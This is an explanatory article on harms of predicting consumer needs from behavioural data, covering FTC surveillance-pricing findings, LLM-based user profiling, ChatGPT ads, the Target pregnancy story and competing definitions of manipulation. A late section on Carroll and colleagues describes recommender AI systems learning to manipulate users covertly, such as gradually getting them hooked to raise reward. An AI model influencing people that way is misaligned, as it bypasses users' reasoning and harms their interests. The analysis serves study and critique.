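# Harms of predicting consumer needs from behavioural data: manipulation, targeted exploitation, price discrimination and filter bubbles

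## How activity logs become predictions of what people need

Need prediction uses records of what a person has done to estimate what they want, need or are about to do. These records form an activity log, which includes the pages the person viewed, their searches, purchases, locations and clicks, and lately their chats with AI assistants. Shops, advertisers, social platforms and banks keep such logs. Personalisation begins when a business uses its estimates to change what it shows, tells or charges a particular person.

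Critics of personalisation mostly worry about four harms. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, often without their noticing, though philosophers and lawyers disagree about exactly where it begins. Targeted exploitation means using knowledge of a person's vulnerability to gain at their expense. A vulnerability is any lasting or temporary condition, such as addiction, distress, debt or inexperience, that makes someone easier to exploit. Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing for reasons other than cost. A filter bubble forms when personalisation narrows what a person comes across.

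All four harms start from the same chain of steps, which is older than the current technology. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014), a legal study of online advertising, split it into five phases: firms collect data, store it, analyse it, disclose it to other firms and use it to target ads. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, ordered eight companies that supply pricing and customer-profiling tools to hand over information. The FTC's *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) sets out what its staff learned from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The suppliers worked with at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothing shops, online casinos and sports-betting firms.

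### From a click to a decision

Mara, an invented shopper, has a three-week-old baby. At two in the morning she opens an online pharmacy on her phone, searches for a thermometer, scrolls through the results, puts a $30 model in her cart and falls asleep before paying.

The pharmacy's page contains a pixel, a small piece of code that reports events such as purchases to a server. According to the FTC, such tools can also capture how far down a page a shopper scrolls, which product name she highlights with the mouse and what share of a video she watches, along with her device type, language setting and IP address (which gives a rough location).

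At this point the pharmacy has a series of events but not Mara's name. It links the events with a cookie, a small file in her browser that holds an identifier. The next day she orders infant formula with fast delivery and enters her email address at checkout. The pharmacy can now link the night's browsing to that address and, through it, to her loyalty account, her purchases in its physical shops and anything it has bought from data brokers. The FTC's staff found tools that merge such sources into a single profile and keep adding to it. A tap on a touchscreen in a shop can affect the promotions a customer sees weeks or months later.

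Software then turns the profile into features, which are numbers a model can work with: baby products viewed this week, days since the last visit, share of past purchases at full price, fast delivery (1 for yes, 0 for no). It may also place Mara in a segment such as "new parents". A model combines the features into a score. In one of the simplest versions, logistic regression, the estimated probability that she buys is

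$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

where each $x$ is a feature and each $w$ a weight. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the probabilities fit what thousands of earlier shoppers did. Larger systems replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but the output is still a number between 0 and 1.

Finally, a rule converts the score into an action, such as "send a reminder if $p$ is above 0.3". The log records what Mara does next, and the next round of training uses it.

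### Three kinds of score

The probability of buying is the most common score and the easiest to estimate, because the log already records whether past shoppers bought. FTC staff describe tools that predict how likely a group of shoppers is to buy from a company within the next month.

That score is a poor guide to who should get a discount. For that, a seller needs the change in the probability that the discount (or the ad) causes, which marketers call uplift:

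$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{buy} \mid \text{discount}) - P(\text{buy} \mid \text{no discount})$$

No log contains this number for Mara, because she either got the coupon or did not. The usual solution is an experiment in which the seller gives the coupon to a random half of its shoppers, compares the two groups' purchase rates, and fits a model of how the difference varies with the features.

Willingness to pay, the highest price at which a person would still buy, is even harder to estimate. A shopper buys at $30 only if her willingness to pay is at least $30, so a curve of purchase probability against price is also an estimate of where her willingness to pay lies. The seller can estimate this curve well only if it has charged different prices in the past. Otherwise, it has to rely on indirect signs. FTC staff mention the price bracket of past purchases, and suggest that sorting a list from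 lowest to highest price could be a sign of a shopper's financial sensitivity.

Some invented figures show how the three scores pull apart. The thermometer costs the pharmacy $18. Tom, another shopper, is vaguely interested in one.

| Price offered | Chance Mara buys | Expected profit from Mara | Chance Tom buys | Expected profit from Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26 (with a $4 coupon) | 0.82 | $6.56 | 0.45 | $3.60 |
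| $30 | 0.80 | $9.60 | 0.20 | $2.40 |
| $36 | 0.60 | $10.80 | 0.05 | $0.90 |

A pharmacy that sent coupons to its likeliest buyers would pick Mara and lose about $3, because she would probably have paid full price anyway. The coupon's uplift is 0.02 for her and 0.25 for Tom, so the pharmacy should send it to Tom. FTC staff describe a hypothetical pharmacy that uses the same logic. It leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they are likely to buy regardless, and sends the codes to infrequent buyers who may stop shopping there. If the pharmacy can also set a different price for each person, the most profitable prices in the table are $36 for Mara and $26 for Tom, for a total expected profit of $14.40. The best single price of the three, $30, yields $12.00.

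### How one score leads to different harms

The same score can have several uses. According to an FTC staff post, techniques for targeting ads can potentially target prices too. The pharmacy's estimate that Mara is a tired new parent in a hurry could determine which ad she keeps seeing, what she pays, which thermometer appears at the top of her results, or what a shopping assistant recommends to her.

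If the pharmacy uses the estimate to set her price, that is personalised pricing, in which a seller uses a consumer's personal data to set a price, discount or coupon for that person. Critics call it surveillance pricing. In dynamic pricing, by contrast, the price moves with supply and demand but is the same for every buyer at a given moment. Charging Mara $36 and Tom $26 for the same thermometer is price discrimination, because the pharmacy's cost is $18 either way.

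Ranking can raise Mara's bill even if every customer is charged the same price for each product. In one of the FTC's hypothetical cases, a shop profiles a customer as a new parent and fills the first page of her results with more expensive baby thermometers. If a shop did this to Mara, she could end up paying more, but comparing the price of one thermometer across many accounts would not reveal it.

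The staff's clearest example of manipulation involves a betting site. When a visitor lingers on the homepage and moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab, the site shows a pop-up of popular sporting events. The list of matches is ordinary information, but the timing worries people because the site has detected a decision to leave and acts to interrupt it. In the examples closest to exploitation, companies act on a person's circumstances. A supplier of health products promotes stress-relief supplements to homeowners in a flooded area. A car dealer infers from someone's use of a showroom kiosk that they are a first-time buyer who may know less about the options, then promotes particular financing rates to them. The inference alone does not make this exploitation, since a dealer could also use it to decide who needs a slower explanation of how car loans work.

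Filter bubbles can form without anyone intending them. They come from recommender systems, the software that picks and orders items for each user based on predictions of how that user will respond. Suppose Mara clicks on baby products for a month, so the system shows her more of them. She can click only on what appears, so the next batch of training data contains even less evidence that she also likes cycling and crime novels. In principle, this can continue until her feed reflects only that month of her life. Whether real feeds behave this way depends on how much variety the designers build in and how much people find elsewhere.

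### What language models add

Older systems turned a log into a category or a list of numbers. *User Modeling in the Era of Large Language Models* (Tan and Jiang, 2023) traces the field from word counts through embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar people or items close together) to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Before language models, each task usually needed its own model and its own labelled examples. With a language model, a developer can ask a question instead, such as the paper's example of whether someone who bought an Apple watch yesterday will consider buying running shoes.

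A prompt in *RAISE* (2026) has a language model infer, from a shopper's sequence of views and cart additions, the three most urgent reasons that shopper might buy, with a confidence level for each. If the shopper has viewed products but added none to the cart, the prompt caps every confidence level below 0.5. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting the user's "most likely next need". The *Large Behavior Model* (2026) uses one language model, given a customer's past transactions, to predict both purchases and responses to promotions.

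*From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system that a major Japanese bank uses to profile tens of millions of customers for marketing. Running a language model over every customer's history would cost an estimated $10,000 to $100,000, and the bank would have to repeat it as the histories grew. Instead, the model interprets purchase patterns that many customers share, and each customer is given the descriptions of the patterns they match. A pattern can combine several purchases. Baby formula, diapers and a crib together suggest a recent birth far more strongly than any of them does alone. At the bank, a pattern is a payee or payer plus the direction of the money, so a payment to a music school suggests a parent or a student, and income from the school suggests a teacher. The descriptions are in plain language, such as "recently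 had a child", and marketing staff can search for customers by description. Previously, staff read transactions by hand and did not try to infer life events.

Some of the descriptions come close to identifying vulnerabilities. When the researchers ran the method on a public set of Amazon purchases, a personal-development workbook produced the description "recently initiated a mental health or therapy journey", with a rating of 0.45 out of 1. Accuracy was fair for pregnancy and near chance for job loss and divorce, but even a wrong guess can determine what somebody sees.

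People tell chat assistants some of their needs directly, so nobody has to infer them. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the profile that a platform builds privately from clicks with what people now tell an assistant, for example that they want a quiet hotel near a venue or nothing emotionally intense this week. Assistants can also keep such details. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, describes assistants that store summaries of past conversations, look up a user's purchase history, and draw on behavioural profiles that other models compile in the background. Users may have no easy way to see what those profiles contain.

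In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to adult users on the cheaper tiers of ChatGPT, and by the end of August its ad business had reached an annualised revenue rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that software turns the conversation into search queries, a language model interprets the chat and proposes ads, and an auction sets placement and price. The queries are predictions, in words, of what the user needs. Advertisers cannot see them, according to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

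It is less clear how much of the log ChatGPT uses to choose ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads as inputs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, writes that ads are based on the current conversation, not on past chats or memories. OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it labels ads and separates them visually from answers. This separation matters for manipulation because, as Liu and colleagues argue, commercial influence is harder to recognise when it is presented as advice. Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI started testing in September 2026 (*Reimagining advertising with AI*), bring ads and answers closer together by letting users who click an ad in ChatGPT talk to an agent that a business sponsors.

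### The benefits

The benefit people notice most is less searching. Mara does need a thermometer, and a pharmacy that shows her thermometers at two in the morning saves her some trouble. Zuiderveen Borgesius, although mainly concerned with privacy, grants that many people prefer targeted ads to random ones and appreciate an online bookshop's recommendations. Sampson and Bogen note that an assistant with some background on a user can give a relevant answer without the user having to explain everything.

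Personalisation also lowers prices for some people. Tom gets a thermometer for $26 that he would probably not have bought at $30, and he might lose that discount if a rule forced the pharmacy to charge everyone the same price. Ads fund free services such as email, translation, news, video and now AI assistants. OpenAI says its ads fund free and low-cost access and help people discover relevant products. It also reports no effect on consumer trust metrics, but gives no figures. Most claims about benefits come from companies that profit from the practice, so they need the same scrutiny as claims about harm.

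### Possible, attempted and measured harm

A harm is possible when the data, tools and incentive for it all exist. It is attempted when evidence such as an internal document, a contract or a live campaign shows that someone set out to do it. It is measured when someone has compared what happened to people with what would have happened otherwise and found them worse off.

The FTC's study shows how easily what a pricing tool could do is confused with what companies do with it. In the FTC's announcement, its then chair, Lina Khan, said that retailers "frequently use" personal information to set targeted prices. The staff were more cautious in their summaries, reporting that some suppliers objected to having their tools described as a way to set individual prices and that work on the effects on prices was "still underway". Every example in the summaries is hypothetical because the agency has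 to protect the companies' trade secrets, so a reader cannot tell whether the example of the new parent's thermometers disguises a practice that staff found in a document or only illustrates what a tool could do. The Commission voted 3–2 to allow publication. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented, objecting to a rush to meet "a nakedly political deadline" before the staff had established the effects on prices.

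Several suppliers in the study said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed gains in profit margin of 1–4%. These are sellers' claims about their own products, and they don't show whether the gains came at shoppers' expense. Revenue can grow because people like Tom buy more, and margins can grow because costs fall. The study is good evidence that the harms are possible and that businesses buy the tools, but it does not measure a loss to shoppers.

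Each harm is measured differently. Showing price discrimination requires finding two buyers who pay different prices for the same item at the same time, and ruling out differences in cost. The natural test for manipulation is to assign people at random to targeted or untargeted messages, then check whether the targeted group made choices it regrets. Measuring exploitation requires evidence about outcomes, such as the debts of gamblers who received personalised offers compared with those of similar gamblers who did not. Measuring filter bubbles requires comparing a personalised feed with what the same people would otherwise have seen. Finding harm this way doesn't show that the platform intended it, since a feed can narrow without anyone there wanting it to.

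## Tests of how much activity data reveal about a person

A model that predicts needs gives an answer whether or not it is accurate, so researchers test it on people whose age, politics or personality they already know from a questionnaire. The model guesses these traits from each person's activity log alone, and the researchers count how often it is right. They compare the result with a baseline, the score a guesser would get without seeing the log. In a group that is 60% men, guessing "man" every time is right 60% of the time, so a model that scores 62% has learned very little.

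### Likes, incomes and Snapchat sessions

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) was the early landmark study of Facebook likes. It compressed the likes of about 58,000 users into a short list of numbers per person and fitted regressions to the result. The model was tested on pairs made up of one person from each group, and it gave the higher score to the right person in 88% of pairs of gay and straight men, 95% of pairs of Black and white Americans, and 85% of pairs of Democrats and Republicans. This is a forgiving test because the result does not depend on how rare either group is in the population.

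The same likes predicted personality less accurately. The review article *Toward Psychoinformatics* gives correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and measured traits, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The square of a correlation is the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for, so 0.40 corresponds to 16%. Later studies found similar correlations. A meta-analysis summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported 0.43 for the incomes of 2,623 Americans. A correlation of that size lets an advertiser profitably sort a million people into a richer half and a poorer half despite many mistakes, but it predicts any one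 person's income poorly.

What someone will do in the next hour seems easier to predict than what they are like. *Context-Aware Prediction of User Engagement on Online Social Platforms* (Peters, Baten and colleagues, 2023) used logs from 79,175 people who opened Snapchat every day to predict how a user would divide an hour's use between posting or messaging and watching. Past behaviour in the app accounted for about 35% of the variation. Adding context, such as the time, the weather, the type of place and whether the phone was on Wi-Fi, raised this to 52%. Context combined with a very short history accounted for 44%. A rule that made platforms delete old records might therefore reduce their predictive power less than regulators hoped. Daily users are presumably the most regular, though, and occasional users may be harder to predict.

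### What Target did and what people retold

In the most famous case of need prediction, the US retailer Target supposedly knew that a teenager was pregnant before her father did. The journalist Charles Duhigg told the story in The New York Times' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), though most of the article covers better-documented material.

Target's marketers asked a statistician, Andrew Pole, to identify pregnant customers in their second trimester, before public birth records alerted other shops. Pole started with the purchase histories of women on the company's baby-shower registry, who had volunteered their due dates. These women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole used about 25 such products to calculate a pregnancy score and estimate a due date. He then scored every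 regular female shopper in the national database, which gave him a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. Pole described the project at an industry conference in 2010, according to the conference's founder, Eric Siegel, whose account appears in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy* (Piatetsky, 2014).

An unnamed Target executive told Duhigg that some women reacted badly to baby mailers, so the company put lawn mowers next to diapers and wineglasses next to infant clothes to make the baby ads look random. "As long as we don't spook her, it works," the executive said. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies but refused to identify any. If the executive's account is right, Target tried to influence customers without their noticing, which matters more for the question of manipulation than its pregnancy-prediction score does.

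The article gives no figure for how often the score was right. Its "87 percent" refers to Jenny Ward of Atlanta, a shopper whom a Target employee invented as an illustration. The teenager's story comes from one employee, who recalled a man angrily bringing his daughter's coupons to a shop outside Minneapolis and later apologising because she was due in August. Retellings made the story more certain or more specific. A Forbes headline stated as fact that Target had worked out the pregnancy. *Target Using Predictive Analytics to Increase Value Capture*, from Harvard's D3, gives the girl's age as 16, which is not in the original. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 170* places the family in Atlanta, where the fictional shopper lives.

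Even if the Target story were true, it would be weak evidence that the company could predict pregnancy. A 2020 essay, *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father*, points out that coupon books sent entirely at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers whose fathers did not know. Siegel adds that Target's habit of hiding baby ads among others makes it less likely that the girl received an obvious all-baby mailer. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky quotes, explains the mixed booklets more simply, saying Target knew that many of the women receiving them were not pregnant.

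### Why most of the people flagged may be false alarms

Fung points out that when a condition is rare, even a fairly good model flags more people without it than with it. If 2% of a betting site's 10,000 users have a gambling problem, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everybody else will flag 160 people with a problem and 980 without one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
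|---|---|---|---|
| Has a gambling problem | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged user has the problem is

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.02}{0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.98} \approx 0.14$$

Of the users the model flags, 14% have a gambling problem, which is seven times the base rate of 2%, but the other 86% do not. On the one-from-each-group test that Kosinski and colleagues used, this model would score 85%, the same as their model for Democrats and Republicans. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the model classifies 90% of users correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

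Targeting can be harmful even when most of its predictions about individuals are wrong. A hundred free-bet offers sent at random reach two problem gamblers, while a hundred sent to flagged users reach 14. That 14% is enough for someone who wants to exploit gamblers, because an offer sent to the wrong person costs almost nothing.

The 980 people whom the model flagged wrongly face a separate harm. At best they get irrelevant offers. If the site passes the flag to a lender, or a data broker adds them to a list of a sensitive group, they carry a label that they may never see and so cannot correct. If the site instead uses the flag to offer help, such as a limit on deposits, false alarms do little harm because people can ignore the message. The greater concern is then the 40 problem gamblers whom the model missed and who get no offer of help. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms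 but misses more problem gamblers. For half of the flags to be right while the model still catches 80% of problem gamblers, it could wrongly flag only about 1.6% of the other users.

### What a stream of ads gives away

A platform uses its own estimates of people to choose their ads, so the ads reveal some of those estimates. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider could recover from the ads. Their data came from volunteers in the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project, who filled in a questionnaire and installed a browser plugin that copied the ads in their Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023. After filtering, the researchers had data on 891 users and 435,314 impressions (single showings of an ad).

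They gave the ads to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that can also read images, without training it on the answers. The model first wrote a caption, categories and brand names for each ad. It then read the descriptions from one browsing session, guessed six attributes of the user and wrote its reasons. Finally, it read the reasons from all of a user's sessions and made an overall guess.

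The researchers compared these guesses with baselines from Australian population data, the simplest of which always picks the most common answer in the country. But the volunteers differed a good deal from the population as a whole. Among those who gave their gender as male or female, 64% were men, and only 28 of the 891 users preferred the Liberal–National Coalition. A baseline that always picks the most common answer among the volunteers, which can be calculated from their published breakdown, is harder to beat.

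| Attribute (number of options) | Commonest answer in Australia | Commonest answer among the volunteers | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 36% | 64% | 75% |
| Age bracket (7) | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| Education (3) | 22% | 42% | 45% |
| Employment (3) | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Party preference (5) | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| Income bracket (12) | 9% | 16% | 9% |

The model's clearest success was age, where it doubled the baseline and had an average error of less than one bracket. It also improved on the baseline for gender, but by less. Chen and colleagues present party preference as a dramatic improvement, but the model beat guessing "Labor" all 891 times by about three points. It failed on income. In the model's favour, a real outsider would not know the make-up of the volunteers, and always guessing "Labor" never finds a Greens voter, which the model sometimes does. Even so, the researchers'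 phrase "high accuracy" fits at most two of the six attributes.

Predictions from a single session were less accurate, at 59% for gender and 35% for party. The researchers also compared several models with six people on a sample of 100 sessions. GPT-5 got gender right 76% of the time, against 74% for the people and 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models did no better on party preference, and none got more than 14% of incomes right, which suggests that a session's ads hold little information about either. The larger difference was in cost and speed, as human annotators cost 223 times as much as the automated method and took 52 times as long.

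Chen and colleagues worry about browser extensions such as coupon finders, which already have permission to read pages. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped letting advertisers target sensitive categories such as political beliefs and health causes, but an extension could collect the ads a user sees and guess such details from them. The researchers simulated this attack and report no case of anyone carrying it out. They also saw more gambling ads among socioeconomically vulnerable users, so ads can put people at risk as well as reveal things about them.

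### Models that read a person's screen

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a general user model that is not limited to activity on one platform. It is a list of plain-language statements about one person, each with a confidence score, which a language model writes and revises as it processes emails or screenshots. After a wedding invitation appears on screen, the list might include "User is invited to friend's wedding" with confidence 1.0 and a need to buy or rent a suit with confidence 0.4, which is information a shop would pay for.

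In the first test, 18 people each gave the system their last 200 emails and judged ten of the statements it produced. They marked 76% as correct, including every statement with the highest confidence score. In the second, five people let the system monitor their screens for five days and marked 79% as correct. Some of these statements were intimate. One participant confirmed being unhappy at work, and another confirmed being stressed by unread emails.

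Neither percentage has a proper baseline. The researchers acknowledge that accurate statements can be trivial, and "values their privacy" is true of nearly everyone. They compared the full system with versions that had some parts removed, which scored 73% and 74%, too close to the full system's score to show a meaningful difference. Showing participants statements written about someone else would have revealed how much of the 76% came from statements that were flattering or obvious.

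On emails, the full system's stated confidence was more accurate than that of a version without retrieval of older statements. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the statement is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17 and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. On screens the system scored 0.28, worse than always stating 50%, mainly because its confidence in true statements was too low.

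One person's model mistook a phishing email for a sign of real interest and gave that statement a fairly high confidence score. Other models gave too much weight to a single hobby or recent purchase. Participants marked 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations, although a filter was supposed to remove such material. Most of the email group came from a university, and the five screen users were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of those acquaintances. Shaikh and colleagues designed the system to run on the user's own machine, and they warn against using it for advertising, persuasion or surveillance.

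Much less data can be enough for a rough profile. In *The Neighborhood*, a demonstration at the 2026 International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), Yu, Símon and Wilson asked 262 people to spend at least five minutes on a fake social network they had built and filled with bots. Participants learned only afterwards that a language model, GPT-4o, could write a profile of them from what they had posted, liked and followed, and 218 of them went on to get a report. Checked against recruitment records, the model was right about gender 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing, and about age 43% of the time. The most common age group, 25 to 34, made up 37% of participants, so if the scoring used the same groups, the model did only slightly better on age than always guessing 25 to 34.

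The researchers conclude that likes and follows add a lot to what posts reveal, but their evidence is thin. The scores were only two points higher than in an earlier trial on other people's Reddit posts, and the correlation between a participant's activity and the ratings they gave the report was 0.09. Some participants had typed their region into their profile, so the model could copy it, and others had entered fake details. The demonstration did surprise participants. Most had called themselves very protective of their data, and 57% said afterwards that they expected to think more carefully about what they did online.

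### Which inferences people accept

An accurate inference about someone is not necessarily welcome. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable*, adapted the general user model to exported ChatGPT histories and showed 18 regular users what a language model could conclude about them. Each person rated about 12 inferences (215 in total), half of which they had picked themselves and half of which the software had picked as the most sensitive.

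Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, against 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One woman did not dispute that she might be socially isolated, but it bothered her that the system could infer this from her chats.

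Participants wanted different remedies for inaccurate inferences and for accurate ones that exposed something private. Twenty-two inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. For instance, the software had treated a pasted job description as a fact about the user, or a single request as a habit. Participants wanted to correct or delete these. Another 15 uncomfortable inferences were accurate but revealed private information, such as unpublished research or a legal matter connected with gender identity. Participants wanted limits on who could use these.

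Participants' comfort depended most on who received the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools acted on it. Participants reasoned that they had agreed to an exchange with the platform but with no one else. They were most comfortable sharing inferences about their interests and least comfortable sharing those about their relationships, with averages of 2.89 and 2.09 when the recipient was an advertiser. One participant feared that advertisers who knew about a lasting problem would design tricks around it. The ratings leave unclear how people feel about ads inside ChatGPT, where the platform itself does the matching, because the questions paired each recipient with only one use.

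The 18 participants were young, American and used to AI, and the inferences came from a research tool that may differ from what OpenAI builds. They also saw the evidence for each inference, including the messages behind it. Shoppers who have been scored for likely pregnancy or flagged for gambling normally do not see such evidence.

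## Arguments about when targeted influence is manipulation or exploitation

Scholars disagree about when using predictions to influence consumers becomes manipulation or exploitation. Some look at whether consumers act against their own interests as a result, and others at whether the influence is hidden or intended.

### Finding a buyer's weak moments

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined the term "market manipulation" for the way sellers profit from mistakes that most people make, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) calls this "nudging for profit" and argues that activity logs could make it far more powerful. A $9.99 price tag earns a shop a little extra from shoppers in general, while a log lets a seller look for the mistakes of one particular shopper. The seller also designs the screen on which she buys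 and can reach her on her phone at any hour, instead of waiting for her to walk in.

A firm could look for customers' weak moments by modelling what a sensible buyer would do and searching millions of transactions for purchases that depart from the model. What is sensible varies from person to person, so Calo thinks it would be more practical to learn each customer's usual behaviour. The firm would record the circumstances, such as the time of day, the place or the colour of the web page, whenever a customer does something unusual that earns it money. When the same circumstances return, it would make her an offer, without needing to know why the pattern holds.

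Firms can also personalise their sales pitches. In persuasion profiling, software tries different arguments on a person and records which ones work. Someone who follows the crowd sees toothpaste described as "best selling", while someone who fears missing out sees "while supplies last". Calo adds that firms can use one disclosure to obtain the next. In experiments, people were more willing to give a computer their date of birth if it first told them when it was made.

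On this view anyone can be vulnerable for a short time. Calo imagines a firm that counts the decisions a person makes on her phone and targets her when she is most worn out. This example relies on the theory that willpower runs down with use, which large replication studies have since failed to support. His broader argument doesn't need that theory, because a firm can act on any pattern in its own sales data. Calo admits he is partly speculating about whether firms will do this, but he cites two early signs, a patent application for ads based on behavioural economics and a trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable consumers.

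### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation interferes with a person's decision without their awareness. In their example, a car-dealership manager wants her staff to work late. If she argues that summer evenings bring more commission, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, but they still know what is happening and why they stay. Manipulators can deceive a person, or mention, as if by accident, something the person feels guilty about when they want that person to give in.

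Two cases show how much weight Susser and colleagues put on awareness. In both, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, your friends tempt you with the finest martinis and you give in. In the second, other friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where you will see them, and you stay sober. The philosophers count only the second as manipulation, although it did you good, because your friends' plan shaped your decision without your knowing.

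Critics reply that some manipulation is visible. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept secrecy as a useful proxy for manipulation but point out that guilt trips work even when the victim sees them coming. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who sees a guilt trip can weigh it like any other pressure. On their view, if she can't resist it, she has been coerced, and if she gives in when she could have resisted, she has acted on a bad reason. This preserves their definition of manipulation as hidden influence by classifying visible guilt trips as something else. But it assumes that people can discount a pressure once they notice it, and plenty of shoppers hurry when they see a countdown clock they suspect is fake.

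The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a different worry, that nobody sees everything that influences them. Susser and colleagues say a graphic warning on a cigarette packet doesn't have to explain the psychology that makes it effective, because people correctly assume that health officials put it there to discourage smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to add the warnings so that smokers would switch to drinking.

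This standard also separates ordinary nudges from manipulative ones. A nudge steers people by arranging their choices, without forbidding anything or changing the cost much, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for nudges driven by large amounts of data. While a cafeteria arranges its shelves once for everybody, an app can arrange options differently for each user and adjust them after seeing what the user chooses. Susser and colleagues regard hypernudges as harder to resist because they aim at an individual's weaknesses. They are also harder to notice because each user sees a different arrangement.

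According to Susser and colleagues, manipulative practices are typically hidden, exploit a weakness in how someone decides, and target particular people, but only hiddenness is necessary. A companion article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, includes all three features in its definition of online manipulation. A hidden influence that fails to affect anyone's decision is still a manipulative practice, even though it has not manipulated anyone.

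### Manipulation that nobody planned

Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. Often no one does, because software has learned by trial and error what makes people click. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses such cases and describes four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not settle on one definition.

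A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise the reward its developers train it on. To check for this incentive, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows showing what affects what. If a path runs from the system's action through the user's state (such as mood or habits) to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state. The period the reward covers also matters. No recommender system can get someone hooked with a single video, but one rewarded for viewing over months could learn to do it gradually. A system with this incentive may still never learn to act on it.

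Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They do not claim that it has a mind, and they hold designers responsible either way. One possible test is to block a route by which the system influences users and see whether it finds another. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a simpler standard, borrowed from negligence law, under which foreseeable harm could be enough. It also notes that small harms, such as an evening spent scrolling, add up over the years.

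Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Harm is also hard to measure, because people's tastes and moods change even without the system's influence.

### One payday loan under rival definitions

Leon, an invented warehouse worker, is paid on the 28th, but his rent is due on the 25th. A budgeting app predicts from his transactions that he will be $300 short. On the evening of the 24th, it shows him an ad for a two-week loan of $300 with a $45 fee. The ad is truthful and states the fee, which is equivalent to about 390% a year. The lender has found that people who see the ad the night before their rent is due rarely compare offers. The ad doesn't mention why it appeared that night.

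Changing one detail at a time shows where the definitions disagree.

| Version of the ad | Calo: does the seller profit from a lapse in self-interest? | Susser and colleagues: is the influence hidden on purpose? | Carroll and colleagues: which features are present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Yes | Yes, if Leon would not suspect the timing | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm depends on the outcome |
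| The ad explains why Leon is seeing it now | Yes, if he still fails to compare offers | No | Covertness largely disappears |
| Software learned the timing and nobody at the lender noticed | Probably | No | Incentive and covertness; intent needs testing |
| A charity offers a free loan with the same hidden timing | No | Yes | Covertness without obvious harm |

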